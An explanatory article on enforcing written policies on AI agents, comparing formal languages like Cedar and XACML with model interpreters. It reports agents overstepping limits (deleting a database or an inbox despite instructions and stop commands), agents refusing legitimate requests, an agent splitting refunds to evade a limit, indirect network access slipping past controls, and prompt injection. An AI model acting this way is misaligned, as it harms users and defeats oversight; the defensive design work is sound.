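# Enforcing written security policies on AI agents: formal rules, model interpretation, and how to check either

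## What it takes to enforce a written policy on an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as ones that send email or issue refunds. Organisations that deploy agents mostly write the limits on them in ordinary language, as they do for human staff. Enforcing such a policy means making sure that each action the agent attempts complies with it. Engineers mainly do this either by translating the text into a formal policy language, which a program evaluates the same way every time, or by having a language model read the text and judge each action. Companies sell both kinds of system in 2026, but with either kind someone still has to check that the verdicts match the written policy.

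The model inside an agent only produces text. According to Google Cloud's product documentation, the agent software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, the model suggests using one of them, and the software runs the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the model has enough information to finish. Each suggestion is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for example refund(order 17, $89). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) includes any model-driven request that makes an outside system retrieve, change or transmit information, so requests that only read data also count.

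Take an online shop whose customer-service agent works under a policy of three clauses:

1. No refund above $100 without a manager's approval.
2. Act only on the account of the customer in the conversation.
3. Share personal data with outsiders only where reasonably necessary to fulfil the request.

### Why an instruction is only a request

The quickest way to apply a written policy is to paste it into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. Many products do this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists fourteen policy layers in production agents, five of which rely on the model to follow text in its prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this practice "Pretty Please" enforcement and describes a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told to change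 nothing.

Such an instruction can fail even without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to "Confirm before acting" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It began deleting her email. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue reported that the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the model's memory. She also said it carried on despite repeated commands to stop.

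Attackers can also influence the model, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. A sentence in an incoming email can affect its behavior much as the shop's own policy does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can manipulate into misusing its authority.

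An agent can violate a policy even when the policy is in its prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5, on synthetic policies that included amount limits and own-record access, similar to clauses 1 and 2. Half the requests aimed at a violation. With no policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden call in over 98% of those episodes. With the policy in the prompt, the figure fell to between 13% and 15%, but the agent also refused about 9% of the legitimate requests. The requests were deliberately awkward, so a shop with honest customers would see fewer violations. However, every violation in the test could be identified from a single call and the data around it, so the agent was failing on clauses that leave little to interpret.

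The fall from 98% is a good reason to keep the policy in the prompt. Baracaldo does not object to that, as long as nobody mistakes describing the desired behaviour for enforcing it.

### One refund, from proposal to verdict

The model can affect the shop only through tool calls, so a control can act on those calls. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues centrally in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that the check has to sit there, outside the model, because the model's plan can't be trusted.

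Suppose a customer, Ana, has signed in and asks for a refund on a broken coffee grinder, order 17, which cost $140. The agent looks up the order and the model proposes refund(order 17, $140). Before any money moves, the enforcement point, a component between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call and sends a query to the decision point, the component that decides whether to allow it. The query must include the information needed for that decision. In a similar example in AWS's *Policy Overview*, a $450 refund under a $500 limit, the enforcement point takes the person's identity from a signed login token, the action from the tool's name, and the order number and amount from the call's arguments.

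The decision point checks Ana's refund against each clause. Clause 3 does not apply because the call sends no personal data outside the shop. Clause 2 holds because the login token carries customer number 4021 and the order database lists 4021 as the buyer. Clause 1 fails because the amount is over $100 and the decision point finds no manager's approval for this refund, so the verdict is deny. Some systems have a third verdict, besides allow and deny, that refers the call to a person.

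The enforcement point then blocks the call and returns a message instead. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that compiles written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, the message names the clause so that the agent can change its plan. Here the agent could sensibly ask a manager. Once the manager has approved the refund in the shop's approval system, the agent proposes the same call again, the decision point finds the approval, and the refund tool pays. The approval should then expire so that it can't cover a second $140. *NOMOS* treats a customer's confirmation this way. An attempt uses up the confirmation even if the attempt fails, so a retry needs a new one.

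Keeping the enforcement point separate from the decision point lets the shop lower its limit to $80 in one place, without rewriting the refund tool.

The check covers only the requests that pass through it. If the agent can also run scripts that reach the payment provider directly, it can bypass clause 1. The remedy is to make every request go through the check, which computer-security researchers call complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, attributes an incident at OpenAI partly to a lapse of this kind. Agents without direct network access gained it indirectly through a shared service for downloading software packages, which made requests on their behalf.

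Other breaches involve no tool call. If the agent types Ana's address into a chat with a stranger, it breaks clause 3, and a gate on tool calls will miss the breach unless engineers also route replies through the gate. An agent can also skip a step the policy requires. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that requirements about the order of steps made up 54% of a telecom support policy, compared with less than 5% of an airline's policy and of a retailer's. Many of those steps, such as telling a customer to restart a phone and then checking that the restart worked, happen before any call that a gate would stop, or without any such call.

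### Where the facts come from

Every verdict needs a policy text, facts, and a way of applying the text to the facts. In Ana's case, the text is short and fixed, but the facts came from several sources, some more trustworthy than others.

Ana's identity came from a signed record. The login service signs the token and the enforcement point checks the signature, so the model cannot alter it. In its account of Cedar, AWS explains that the model cannot change a customer's tier that comes from a token, but it does write the order quantity in a tool call. A signature does not establish authorisation, as Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) likewise calls for separate tests of claims, credentials and truth. Ana's token shows that someone signed in as Ana, but not that she is entitled to $140.

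The buyer's identity for order 17 came from a tool result. The order database is a good source because only the shop's own systems write to it. An inbox is a much weaker source. Suppose the agent searches the shop's email and finds a message that reads "Refund approved, J. Park, manager". Even if the email tool worked correctly, the text is only a claim by whoever sent the message. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally places tool outputs outside the part of the system that security may depend on. To enforce clause 1, the shop needs an approval register that only managers can write to.

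Kang and colleagues sensibly accept a customer's own messages as evidence of the customer's choices and consent, but accept facts about eligibility only when a tool result confirms them. Ana's "yes, put it back on my card" is therefore enough to establish where the money should go. If she writes that a manager has already agreed by phone, her message does not count as evidence under clause 1.

The last kind of evidence is the agent's own claim, which is safest to ignore. An attacker who has steered the model also controls what it outputs, including claims such as "the user has approved this transfer". Yu and colleagues therefore accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages.

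The model also writes the arguments in a tool call, so only some of them are safe to use in a check. The amount in refund(order 17, $140) is safe because the refund tool will pay exactly that figure. If the model writes $90, Ana gets $90. An argument such as "approved: yes" is only the agent's claim about something outside the call. So is a customer number that the agent types in, which is why the check on clause 2 compared the order database with the login token.

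Engineers must also decide what happens when a fact is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish a precondition, which blocks the call until the system finds the required fact, from a prohibition, which blocks the call only if the system finds a forbidden one. When the approval register is offline, clause 1 blocks Ana's refund if written as a precondition but allows it if written as a prohibition on refunds that a manager has rejected.

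### Two ways of applying the text

In formal evaluation, someone first translates the clause into a language with exact semantics, such as XACML or Cedar, and a program then computes the verdict. For clause 1, the program compares 140 with 100 and looks for an entry in the register. The same request with the same facts always gives the same verdict.

In model interpretation, a language model receives the text of the clause, the proposed call and the conversation, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Google Cloud's product works this way, without translating the text into a policy language. In one of its examples, the model refuses an $89 refund under a constraint that forbids automated refunds over $75. This differs from putting the policy in the agent's prompt because the interpreter is a separate component with one job, and the enforcement point acts on its verdict, so the agent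 cannot forget to check. The interpreter can still misjudge a call. When Shang and colleagues gave three ready-made models this job, violations got through in roughly 10% to 17% of the episodes that aimed at one, about the same range as when the agent policed itself.

That is a poor result for clause 1, which subtraction could enforce. Baracaldo advises using deterministic enforcement wherever the policy's definition supports it, and accepting a probabilistic method where the definition is itself fuzzy. Clause 3 is fuzzy, since no database field records whether it is "reasonably necessary" to give a courier Ana's phone number. Legal theorists would call clauses 1 and 2 rules, because their content is set in advance, and clause 3 a standard, because its content is decided in each case.

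*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to letting a model make enforcement decisions at all. There is no exact specification of what such a model should decide, so nobody can prove that it decides correctly, and an attacker can write inputs that target this model as well as the agent. The paper prefers to translate the policy into a formal language and verify the translation, but it concedes that formal policy languages cannot express words like "sensitive" and "harmful", and that verified translation is an open research problem. An organization that has to enforce clause 3 today therefore has three options: narrow the clause until a program can decide it, send the hard cases to a person, or use a model and measure how it behaves.

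### What to check in either kind of system

Four properties matter whichever method produces the verdicts, and a system can have one of them and lack another.

Consistency means that like cases get the same verdict across repeated runs, different wordings, different models and changes in the surrounding clauses. For example, suppose two customers each need an outside courier to have their phone number, and their cases don't differ in any relevant way. The wording is "the courier" in one conversation and "the delivery company" in the other. An interpreter that allows the first disclosure under clause 3 and denies the second is inconsistent.

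Predictability means that people who know the policy can predict the verdict before the agent tries an action. Suppose the agent refunds $70 on an order on Monday and proposes another $70 on Tuesday. The system adds the two refunds and denies the second because the $140 total is over the limit. It does this every time, so it is consistent. But a support worker who had read only clause 1 could not have predicted the denial, because they would not have known that the limit applied to the whole order.

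Auditability means that an outsider can establish from records what the system decided, on what facts and under which policy text. A log line that reads "refund, $140, allowed" is not enough, because an auditor reading it six months later cannot tell whether a manager approved the payment or whether the limit that day was $150. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers the modest claim that the deployed agent is the one its operator documented. Even to verify this, an auditor needs run records that identify the model, the tool definitions and the version of each control, and has to compare them with what was in force at the time.

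Contestability means that a person affected by a verdict can learn of it, challenge it and have it corrected. If Ana is refused a refund and reads only "I'm unable to help with that", the verdict isn't contestable, because she doesn't learn that a manager could approve the refund or whom to ask. Google Cloud's engine gives the agent a readable reason for each denial, but the customer sees it only if the agent passes it on. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and concluded that few documented deployments reliably make actions traceable to a person, bounded by what that person delegated, and contestable afterwards.

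Accuracy is a fifth property, and none of the other four guarantees it. Yu and colleagues found an example while developing their compiler. A telecom policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. In a replay of recorded conversations that had ended well, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. It would have blocked the same requests on every replay, and an auditor could have reconstructed each refusal from the logs.

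Those 47 refusals are false positives, permitted actions that the system blocks. A false negative is a forbidden action that it lets through, such as Ana's $140 with no approval on file. A shop needs both rates, since a gate that denies everything has no false negatives. To measure them, it needs to know the right answer for each test case. Anyone with the order and the approval register can work that out under clause 1. Two careful managers may disagree about the courier and the phone number under clause 3. The shop can then measure how often the system matches each manager's decision, but it can't count errors without an agreed answer.

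## Deciding which clauses should be rules and which standards

Whoever writes a policy for an agent decides how much of each clause to settle in advance. The shop could replace "only where reasonably necessary" with a list of permitted disclosures, or it could drop the $100 limit and require only that refunds be "reasonable". Legislatures face the same choice, and legal scholars have argued about it since at least the nineteenth century.

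### Before or after the act

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while an adjudicator, such as a judge, decides the content of a standard afterwards. His later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), uses water pollution as an example. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances", and a court decides after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

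How detailed a clause is doesn't depend on whether it is a rule or a standard. Kaplow rejects the assumption, common among commentators, that rules are crude and standards subtle. A tax code consists of rules, yet it draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay. An adjudicator applying a standard has limited time and may consider only a few of the relevant factors. If the shop rewrote clause 3 as a forty-line table of recipients and data fields, it would be a detailed rule. An interpreter reading the present wording might consider only whether the recipient is a courier.

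Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree. A partial list of hazardous substances gives some guidance in advance, and so does knowledge of how the adjudicator works. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, the law is almost as rule-like as one that incorporated the study. He looks at how much of the law's content people and adjudicators have beforehand, whatever its wording.

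By that measure, the shop's clauses are harder to classify than they look. If its privacy officer circulates a memo allowing couriers to have phone numbers, and the interpreter receives the memo along with the policy, Clause 3 becomes more of a rule even though its text hasn't changed. Clause 1 is less of a rule than its dollar figure suggests, because nobody has settled whether the $100 applies to each payment or to the whole order.

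An enforcement point acts on a verdict before the action happens, which complicates the contrast between deciding before and deciding after. Kaplow notes that licences and injunctions work this way too, and that the contrast may then stop mattering. Policy writers still have to choose between settling a class of cases once and deciding the same question each time it arises. For an agent, "in advance" therefore means before it proposes the call.

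### When a rule repays its drafting

A rule takes more work to write than a standard because someone has to do the research first. A standard leaves some of that research to everyone who applies it, first the people deciding how to act and later the adjudicator. Kaplow concludes that rules suit frequent activities, where research done once saves work each time the rule is applied, and that standards suit rare ones. He would specify in advance how dry cleaners may dispose of their fluids, because the many small firms could hardly each study the question. For rarely used chemicals he would consider a standard, because most of the situations a drafter could imagine may never arise.

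If F is the extra cost of drafting the rule and s is the saving on each decision, the rule is cheaper once the number of decisions n satisfies

n > F / s.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialist needs 40 extra hours at $120 an hour to make clause 1 exact, connect it to the approval register and test it, so F is $4,800. Suppose also that a model interpreter costs 2 cents per verdict and a program costs 0.01 cents, so s is $0.0199. The rule becomes cheaper after 4,800 / 0.0199, or about 241,000 decisions. At 300 proposed refunds a day, that takes about two years and two months. If the shop rewrites its refund terms every year and pays the specialist again each time, the rule never recovers its cost.

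The count should include all the decisions a clause governs, not only those that lead to disputes. Kaplow points out that a rule may guide countless people who never go to court, while negligence law produces many lawsuits about situations that were each unlikely to arise. For the shop, n is the number of similar tool calls that reach the clause. Complaints are a poor measure of n, which the shop can instead count from the enforcement point's log.

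So far the sum assumes that the rule and the standard give equally good verdicts, which they rarely do. Let e stand for the average cost of wrong verdicts per decision, that is, the error rate multiplied by the average loss from an error. The condition becomes

n > F / (s + e(standard) − e(rule)),

provided that the bottom line is positive. Suppose the interpreter gets 2% of refunds wrong under clause 1, the program gets none wrong, and a mistake costs $10 on average. Errors then add 20 cents to the saving on each decision, and the break-even point falls to about 21,800 decisions, or 73 days. The price of a model call hardly matters next to that. An error rate of 2% may also be kind to the interpreter, given how the ready-made models did in the test by Shang and colleagues.

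High frequency favours a rule only if somebody can write a good one. For clause 3, a rule may make more mistakes than the interpreter. Suppose the shop replaces the clause with "couriers may have the customer's name and address, and nobody else may have anything". If that rule gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases and the interpreter in 2%, and each mistake again costs $10, the rule costs about 28 cents more per decision than the interpreter. The shop never recovers the cost of drafting the rule, and its losses grow with the number of decisions.

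### Cases the drafter did not foresee

Language limits how precise a rule can be. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Deduction cannot settle those cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them.

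The word "refund" in clause 1 has a penumbra of this kind. Money returned to Ana's card is a clear case. Store credit of $140, a free replacement grinder, and a voucher sent as an apology are less clear. If the clause is written in a formal language, an engineer still has to decide which of these count, and may do so without noticing, by attaching the check to the refund tool but not to the store-credit tool. The program then applies that decision consistently, and the agent can give out $140 in credit without asking anyone.

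More careful drafting helps only up to a point. Hart calls this feature of general terms open texture in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He says nobody should want, even as an ideal, a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance, because drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. The people who banned vehicles preferred a quiet park to one with cars in it. They did not choose between quiet and a child's electric toy car, because they had not thought of one. The shop is in the same position if a neighbour has received Ana's parcel by mistake and asks for her phone number. It wants both to protect her data and to get the parcel to her, and it has never had to rank the two.

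Drafters can force an answer by fixing a definition and applying it to everything that fits. Hart accepts that this provides some certainty, but says it means settling future questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even the core was unreliable. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's example of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet keeping this one out seems to have little to do with the rule's purpose. Fuller concluded, in Schauer's summary, that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. That is too strong for software, since a program can compute a verdict from the wording alone. But the verdict can be bad even in a clear case. If the payment system charges Ana twice for the grinder,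 returning the second $140 is certainly a refund above $100, so clause 1 sends it to a manager even though there is nothing to decide.

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within its purpose. Schauer's earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), traces both faults to the generalisation inside every rule. If a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy diners, the ban keeps out quiet dogs and lets in other noisy guests. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) uses the age of majority as an example. If the law treats people as adults at 21 because the young lack judgement, it will misclassify some mature 20-year-olds and some immature adults. A legislature that adopts the rule anyway has concluded that this arbitrariness is less serious than letting officials assess each person's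 maturity.

Exceptions reduce the misfit, but Kennedy observes that having many narrow rules creates doubt about which one applies. If the shop has separate limits for refunds, credits, apology vouchers and duplicate charges, someone must first decide which of these Ana's $140 is, and that decision can require as much judgement as the rules were meant to save.

### Evasion and hidden reasons

Clear limits also help people who want to get around them. Kennedy writes that rules allow the proverbial "bad man" to "walk the line", deliberately exploiting whatever the rule fails to cover. Kaplow similarly concedes that more specific tax law can be easier to evade. A customer who learns of the $100 limit can split a larger claim in two, and after a denial the agent could do the same with no bad intent, simply to finish the task. A standard such as "do not divide refunds to avoid approval" would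 cover both cases.

Kennedy also collects the replies in favour of rules. One is that a vague prohibition deters good conduct along with bad. Another is that it may fail to deter bad conduct, because people fear an uncertain penalty less than a mild one they expect. The first reply applies directly to agents, since an agent or interpreter working under a vague clause may refuse harmless requests as a precaution. The second has less force at an enforcement point, which blocks the action and doesn't rely on fear.

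A newer argument for vagueness applies where enforcement is expensive. According to *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021), a state that fails to enforce a rule signals fairly clearly that it lacks the capacity, and people can then break the rule to some extent without being punished. Failing to enforce a standard sends a less clear signal, so people may go on complying. The shop would gain little from this on tool calls, because it can check every one. The argument applies more to its human staff, if a supervisor reads only a sample of their chats.

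However, a standard can hide the real reason for a decision. Kennedy says the two great virtues of rules are certainty and the restraint of official arbitrariness, by which he means the covert use of criteria unrelated to a rule's purpose, from corruption to political bias. A model interpreting a standard might find disclosures "reasonably necessary" more readily when the customer writes fluent English, and its stated reason would look the same either way. Clause 1 leaves much less room for this, because the program receives only an amount and an entry in a register.

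Rules can also hide discretion. Cass Sunstein argued in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that when rules are rigid, officials who dislike the results may quietly find ways around them. A manager who thinks the $100 threshold is far too low can approve every request without reading it. Every large refund would then have an approval on file, but without the judgement the shop wanted from its managers.

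### Whether machines end the choice

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers will set goals, and machines will translate them into a vast catalogue of simple commands for all possible scenarios. When a person faces a legal choice, a machine will select the right command, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive, and send it to them. A micro-directive would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to the circumstances as a standard, and the cost trade-off that Kaplow described would disappear.

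An agent's enforcement point already sits where such a machine would need to be. It can reply "give this courier the phone number but not the email address" before anything has happened. Judgement has also become much cheaper. If a manager spent ten minutes on every decision, at $8 a time, a rule that cost $4,800 to draft would pay for itself after 600 decisions. If a model made each decision for 2 cents, the same rule would need 241,000. Leaving errors aside, the break-even point is about 400 times higher, so standards now make economic sense in many places where they used to be too expensive.

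But that saving is in applying the standard. The shop still hasn't decided whether the neighbour with Ana's parcel may have her number. If the interpreter produces an answer on the spot, clause 3 is still a standard by Kaplow's definition, with a very fast adjudicator. If a machine writes out the full catalogue beforehand and the shop adopts it, clause 3 has become an extremely detailed rule, and Hart's two difficulties return. The catalogue will omit situations that nobody foresaw, and for each entry it does have, someone had to choose how to weigh Ana's privacy against her convenience. Casey and Niblett leave the goals to the lawmakers. To state a goal precisely enough for a machine to do that weighing, the lawmakers would have to decide most of what a standard lets them postpone.

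A smaller version of the idea is practical today. Before launch, the shop could run the interpreter on a few hundred invented disclosures, have the privacy officer confirm or correct each answer, and keep the confirmed answers as rules. If this cut the specialist's 40 hours to four, the break-even point would drop from 241,000 decisions to about 24,000. Cheap models therefore lower the cost of writing rules as well as the cost of interpreting standards, and which option they favor depends on the clause.

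In *Law's Algorithm*, McGinnis and Wasick make the more limited claim that standards lose part of their disadvantage as computers get better at searching past decisions and predicting new ones, because people can more easily find out what a standard requires. McGinnis summarises the argument in Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*. Montana once replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Much litigation followed, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of what it required. McGinnis suggests that an app could soon predict what speed the law would treat as reasonable, given the road, the weather and the time of day.

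The argument is sound for a standard with many past decisions behind it. On the shop's first day, there are no past decisions about couriers to search. A year later there may be several thousand, and if managers have reviewed them and treat them as precedents, staff could look up the answer to most requests for personal data. Clause 3 would then guide people almost as well as a rule in recurring situations, though not in new ones.

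### Sorting the shop's clauses

According to Hart, rules work well where an easily identified act or fact matters so much that few surrounding circumstances would change the answer. A rule against killing works because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly easy to describe. Reasonable care is different because nobody can list beforehand all the circumstances that change what it requires. Stopping to look for traffic normally sacrifices nothing, for example, but it may sacrifice a great deal if the passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital.

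Together with Kaplow's costs, this gives a workable procedure for sorting clauses:

1. Count how many similar calls the clause will govern before the next rewrite, and compare the number with the break-even point.
2. Estimate what a wrong "allow" and a wrong "deny" would each cost, both for the best rule anyone can draft and for the interpreter.
3. Collect about fifty real or invented requests and note every fact that would change a sensible manager's answer. If the same few facts keep recurring, draft a rule with exceptions. If new ones keep appearing, leave a standard.
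4. Check that each fact the rule needs is in a record that a program can read and the agent cannot write.

If the facts are missing, or the variety never runs out, a high count does not rescue the rule. Applied to the shop, with invented volumes, the procedure gives this:

| | Clause 1: refunds above $100 | Clause 2: own account only | Clause 3: personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar calls | 300 a day | 2,000 a day | 50 a day, 45 of them to couriers |
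| Harm of a wrong "allow" | Some money | A stranger sees or changes an account | Data that nobody can take back |
| Variety | Split payments, store credit, duplicate charges | People who help a relative | Small for couriers, large for everyone else |
| Facts on record | Amount, approval | Login token, buyer | Recipient and data field, but not necessity |
| Form | Rule | Rule | Rules for common disclosures, a standard for the rest |

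Clause 1 needs redrafting before anyone turns it into code. A better version would be "No more than $100 in refunds, credit and vouchers on any one order without an entry in the approval register; returning a duplicate charge does not count." This makes clear that split payments and store credit count toward the limit. The $100 figure is partly a convention, since a limit of $90 would have served the shop about as well. Hart's comparison is with the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where it matters very much that the law prescribes a side but little which one.

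Clause 2 is a rule even though it contains no number, because nearly every case can be decided from the token and the order database. It is over-inclusive because it also denies access to a daughter who manages her father's orders. The shop can accept those denials, since letting a stranger into an account is worse, or it can keep a register of helpers whom customers have authorised and exempt them.

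Hart describes a technique for regulating an industry that would also work for clause 3. The legislature requires a "fair rate" or a "safe system" and leaves an administrative body that knows the trade to work out specific rules. The shop's privacy officer can likewise write two rules under clause 3. Couriers under contract may receive the name, address and phone number for the parcels they carry, and no outsider may receive card numbers or passwords for any reason. The first rule covers the 45 courier requests a day, and the second forbids the worst disclosures. "Reasonably necessary" still governs the other five requests.

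A manager could decide those five in under an hour a day. Over four months they would add up to 600 decisions, enough to justify drafting a rule if they were alike. But a neighbour with a parcel, an insurer checking a claim and a repair firm asking for a phone number raise different questions, so there would be few decisions of each kind.

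## Writing rules in a formal policy language and analysing them

Most of the shop's policy now consists of rules that a program could apply. An engineer could write them as if-statements inside the refund tool and the email tool. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the policy language of that name, argues that such code is easy to get wrong, that an auditor has to read the application to find out what it permits, and that every policy change requires a software change. A formal policy language keeps the rules in a separate text, which the decision point evaluates. If the language is restricted enough, other software can also work out what the rules permit before anyone uses them.

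### XACML

XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a specification from the industry body OASIS, which ratified version 1.0 in 2003. An XACML request is a list of attributes, named values that describe who is asking, what they want to act on, the action, and circumstances such as the time. The decision point tests these values against rules, each of which has an effect, Permit or Deny.

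A rule can contain two kinds of test. Its target picks out the requests that the rule concerns, usually by comparing an attribute with a fixed value. Its condition can be more elaborate and can compare attributes with each other, using a library of nearly 300 functions. Rules sit inside policies, which have targets of their own. Because the XML is long-winded, engineers can write ALFA instead, a compact notation that software converts into XACML. Without its declarations, the refund part of the shop's policy might look like this:

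```
policy refunds {
  target clause actionId == "refund"
  apply denyOverrides
  rule ownOrder {
    permit
    condition order.buyer == customer.id
  }
  rule limit {
    target clause amount > 100
    deny
    condition approved == false
    on deny {
      obligation tellAgent {
        message = "A manager must approve this refund."
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The last few lines contain an obligation, an instruction that the decision point returns with its verdict and the enforcement point must carry out. Here the enforcement point has to pass on a message with the denial. An obligation attached to a Permit could require the enforcement point to cancel the manager's approval after use. XACML also has advice, which works the same way except that the enforcement point may ignore it.

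Evaluating a rule gives one of four results. If the target matches and the condition is true, the result is the rule's effect, Permit or Deny. If the target doesn't match or the condition is false, the result is NotApplicable. If the decision point can't evaluate the condition, for instance because the approval register is offline, the result is Indeterminate.

Two rules can give different results for the same request. Ana bought order 17, so ownOrder gives Permit for her $140 refund, while limit gives Deny because she has no approval. The policy's author chooses a combining algorithm to determine the final result. Under deny-overrides, any Deny denies the request, and under permit-overrides, any Permit permits it. Under first-applicable, the decision point checks the rules in their written order and uses the result of the first that applies.

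| Ana's refund | ownOrder | limit | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable, ownOrder first | First-applicable, limit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Permit | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| $140, no approval | Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| $140, register offline | Permit | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |

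Every algorithm permits the $60 refund, so testing only small amounts would not reveal the wrong choice of algorithm. With permit-overrides, clause 1 has no effect on anyone who owns the order. With first-applicable, swapping the order of the two rules reverses the decision on the $140 refund. When the register is offline, deny-overrides returns Indeterminate and leaves the outcome to the enforcement point. The shop should set the enforcement point to block anything except Permit.

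OASIS ratified version 3.0 in January 2013 and corrected it in July 2017, and it is still the latest ratified version. In February 2026, OASIS published a first committee draft of version 4.0, which gives targets and conditions the same structure and merges obligations and advice into "notices". The draft also adds functions such as maximum and sum. A policy could use sum to total the payments on an order if the request listed them. A companion specification, JACAL, expresses the same policies in JSON, a lighter data format than XML.

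### Cedar

Cedar, an open-source policy language designed by AWS, has a single, fixed combining rule. Each Cedar policy is a permit or a forbid. The decision point allows a request if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does. So a request that no policy matches is denied, and a matching forbid always overrides a permit. In XACML's terms, this is deny-overrides with Deny as the result when no policy applies.

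A request names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and a record called the context holds any other facts. Clause 2 and the redrafted clause 1, which puts a $100 limit on everything paid back on one order, could look like this, with amounts in cents:

```
// Clause 2: only on the customer's own orders
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action in [Action::"refund", Action::"credit", Action::"voucher"],
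  resource is Order
)
when { resource.buyer == principal };

// Clause 1: above $100 per order, a manager must approve
forbid (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"refund", Action::"credit", Action::"voucher"],
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.paidBack + context.amount > 10000 }
unless { context.approved || context.duplicateCharge };
```

The principal comes from Ana's login token and the amount from the tool call. The buyer and the sum already refunded come from the order database. The enforcement point fills in "approved" from the approval register and "duplicateCharge" from the payment system, so the model sets neither. For Ana's first $140 refund, the permit matches, but so does the forbid, because 0 + 14,000 cents is more than 10,000. Once a manager has approved the refund, the "unless" clause means the forbid no longer applies, and the refund goes through. If Ana asks for a refund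 on somebody else's order, no permit matches and the request is denied, so the policy doesn't need a separate rule for that case.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests. It therefore cannot add up a list of past refunds, so the order database has to supply the total as a single number. In return, every evaluation finishes, and the order of the policies does not affect the verdict.

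The two disclosure rules under clause 3 are just as easy to write. One permit lets the courier assigned to an order receive any of three data fields, and one forbid blocks card numbers and passwords for everyone. The difficulty starts with the other five requests a day. An engineer can write

```
when { context.reasonablyNecessary }
```

and Cedar will accept it, but somebody or something still has to set that value to true or false. The judgement has moved out of the policy and into whatever fills in the field. Free text causes a second problem. If the agent writes an email to an insurer, the call contains a paragraph rather than a list of data fields, and Cedar's simple wildcard matching won't recognise a home address in it. A list of fields that the agent attached itself would only be the agent's claim.

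According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy whose evaluation fails with an error. This is harmless for a permit, since it leaves one fewer reason to allow the request, but ignoring a forbid removes a restriction. Suppose the register is offline and the enforcement point leaves "approved" out of the request. The forbid then fails with an error, Cedar ignores it, and the permit lets Ana's unapproved $140 through. XACML with deny-overrides would have returned Indeterminate.

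Cedar's validator catches this mistake if the engineers write an accurate schema, which lists the attributes each kind of request and record can have. Here, the schema must mark "approved" as optional. The validator then rejects any policy that reads the attribute without first checking that it exists. The corrected test is "context has approved && context.approved", which treats a missing approval as no approval. The validator also finds misspelled attribute names and comparisons between values of different types.

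Cedar returns the names of the policies that determined a verdict. For Ana's denial, it would name the forbid for clause 1, which the enforcement point could turn into an explanation. If a request is denied because no permit applies, Cedar has no policy to name. An engineer who wants the agent to learn why a call failed therefore has a reason to write a limit as a forbid, even though making it a condition of the permit would be safer when something goes wrong.

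### Searching every possible request

A test suite tries the requests that somebody thought of. Analysis covers all of them at once by treating the policies as a logical formula. If P1 to Pn are the conditions of the permits and F1 to Fm those of the forbids, then Cedar allows a request r when

allow(r) = (P1(r) or ... or Pn(r)) and not (F1(r) or ... or Fm(r)).

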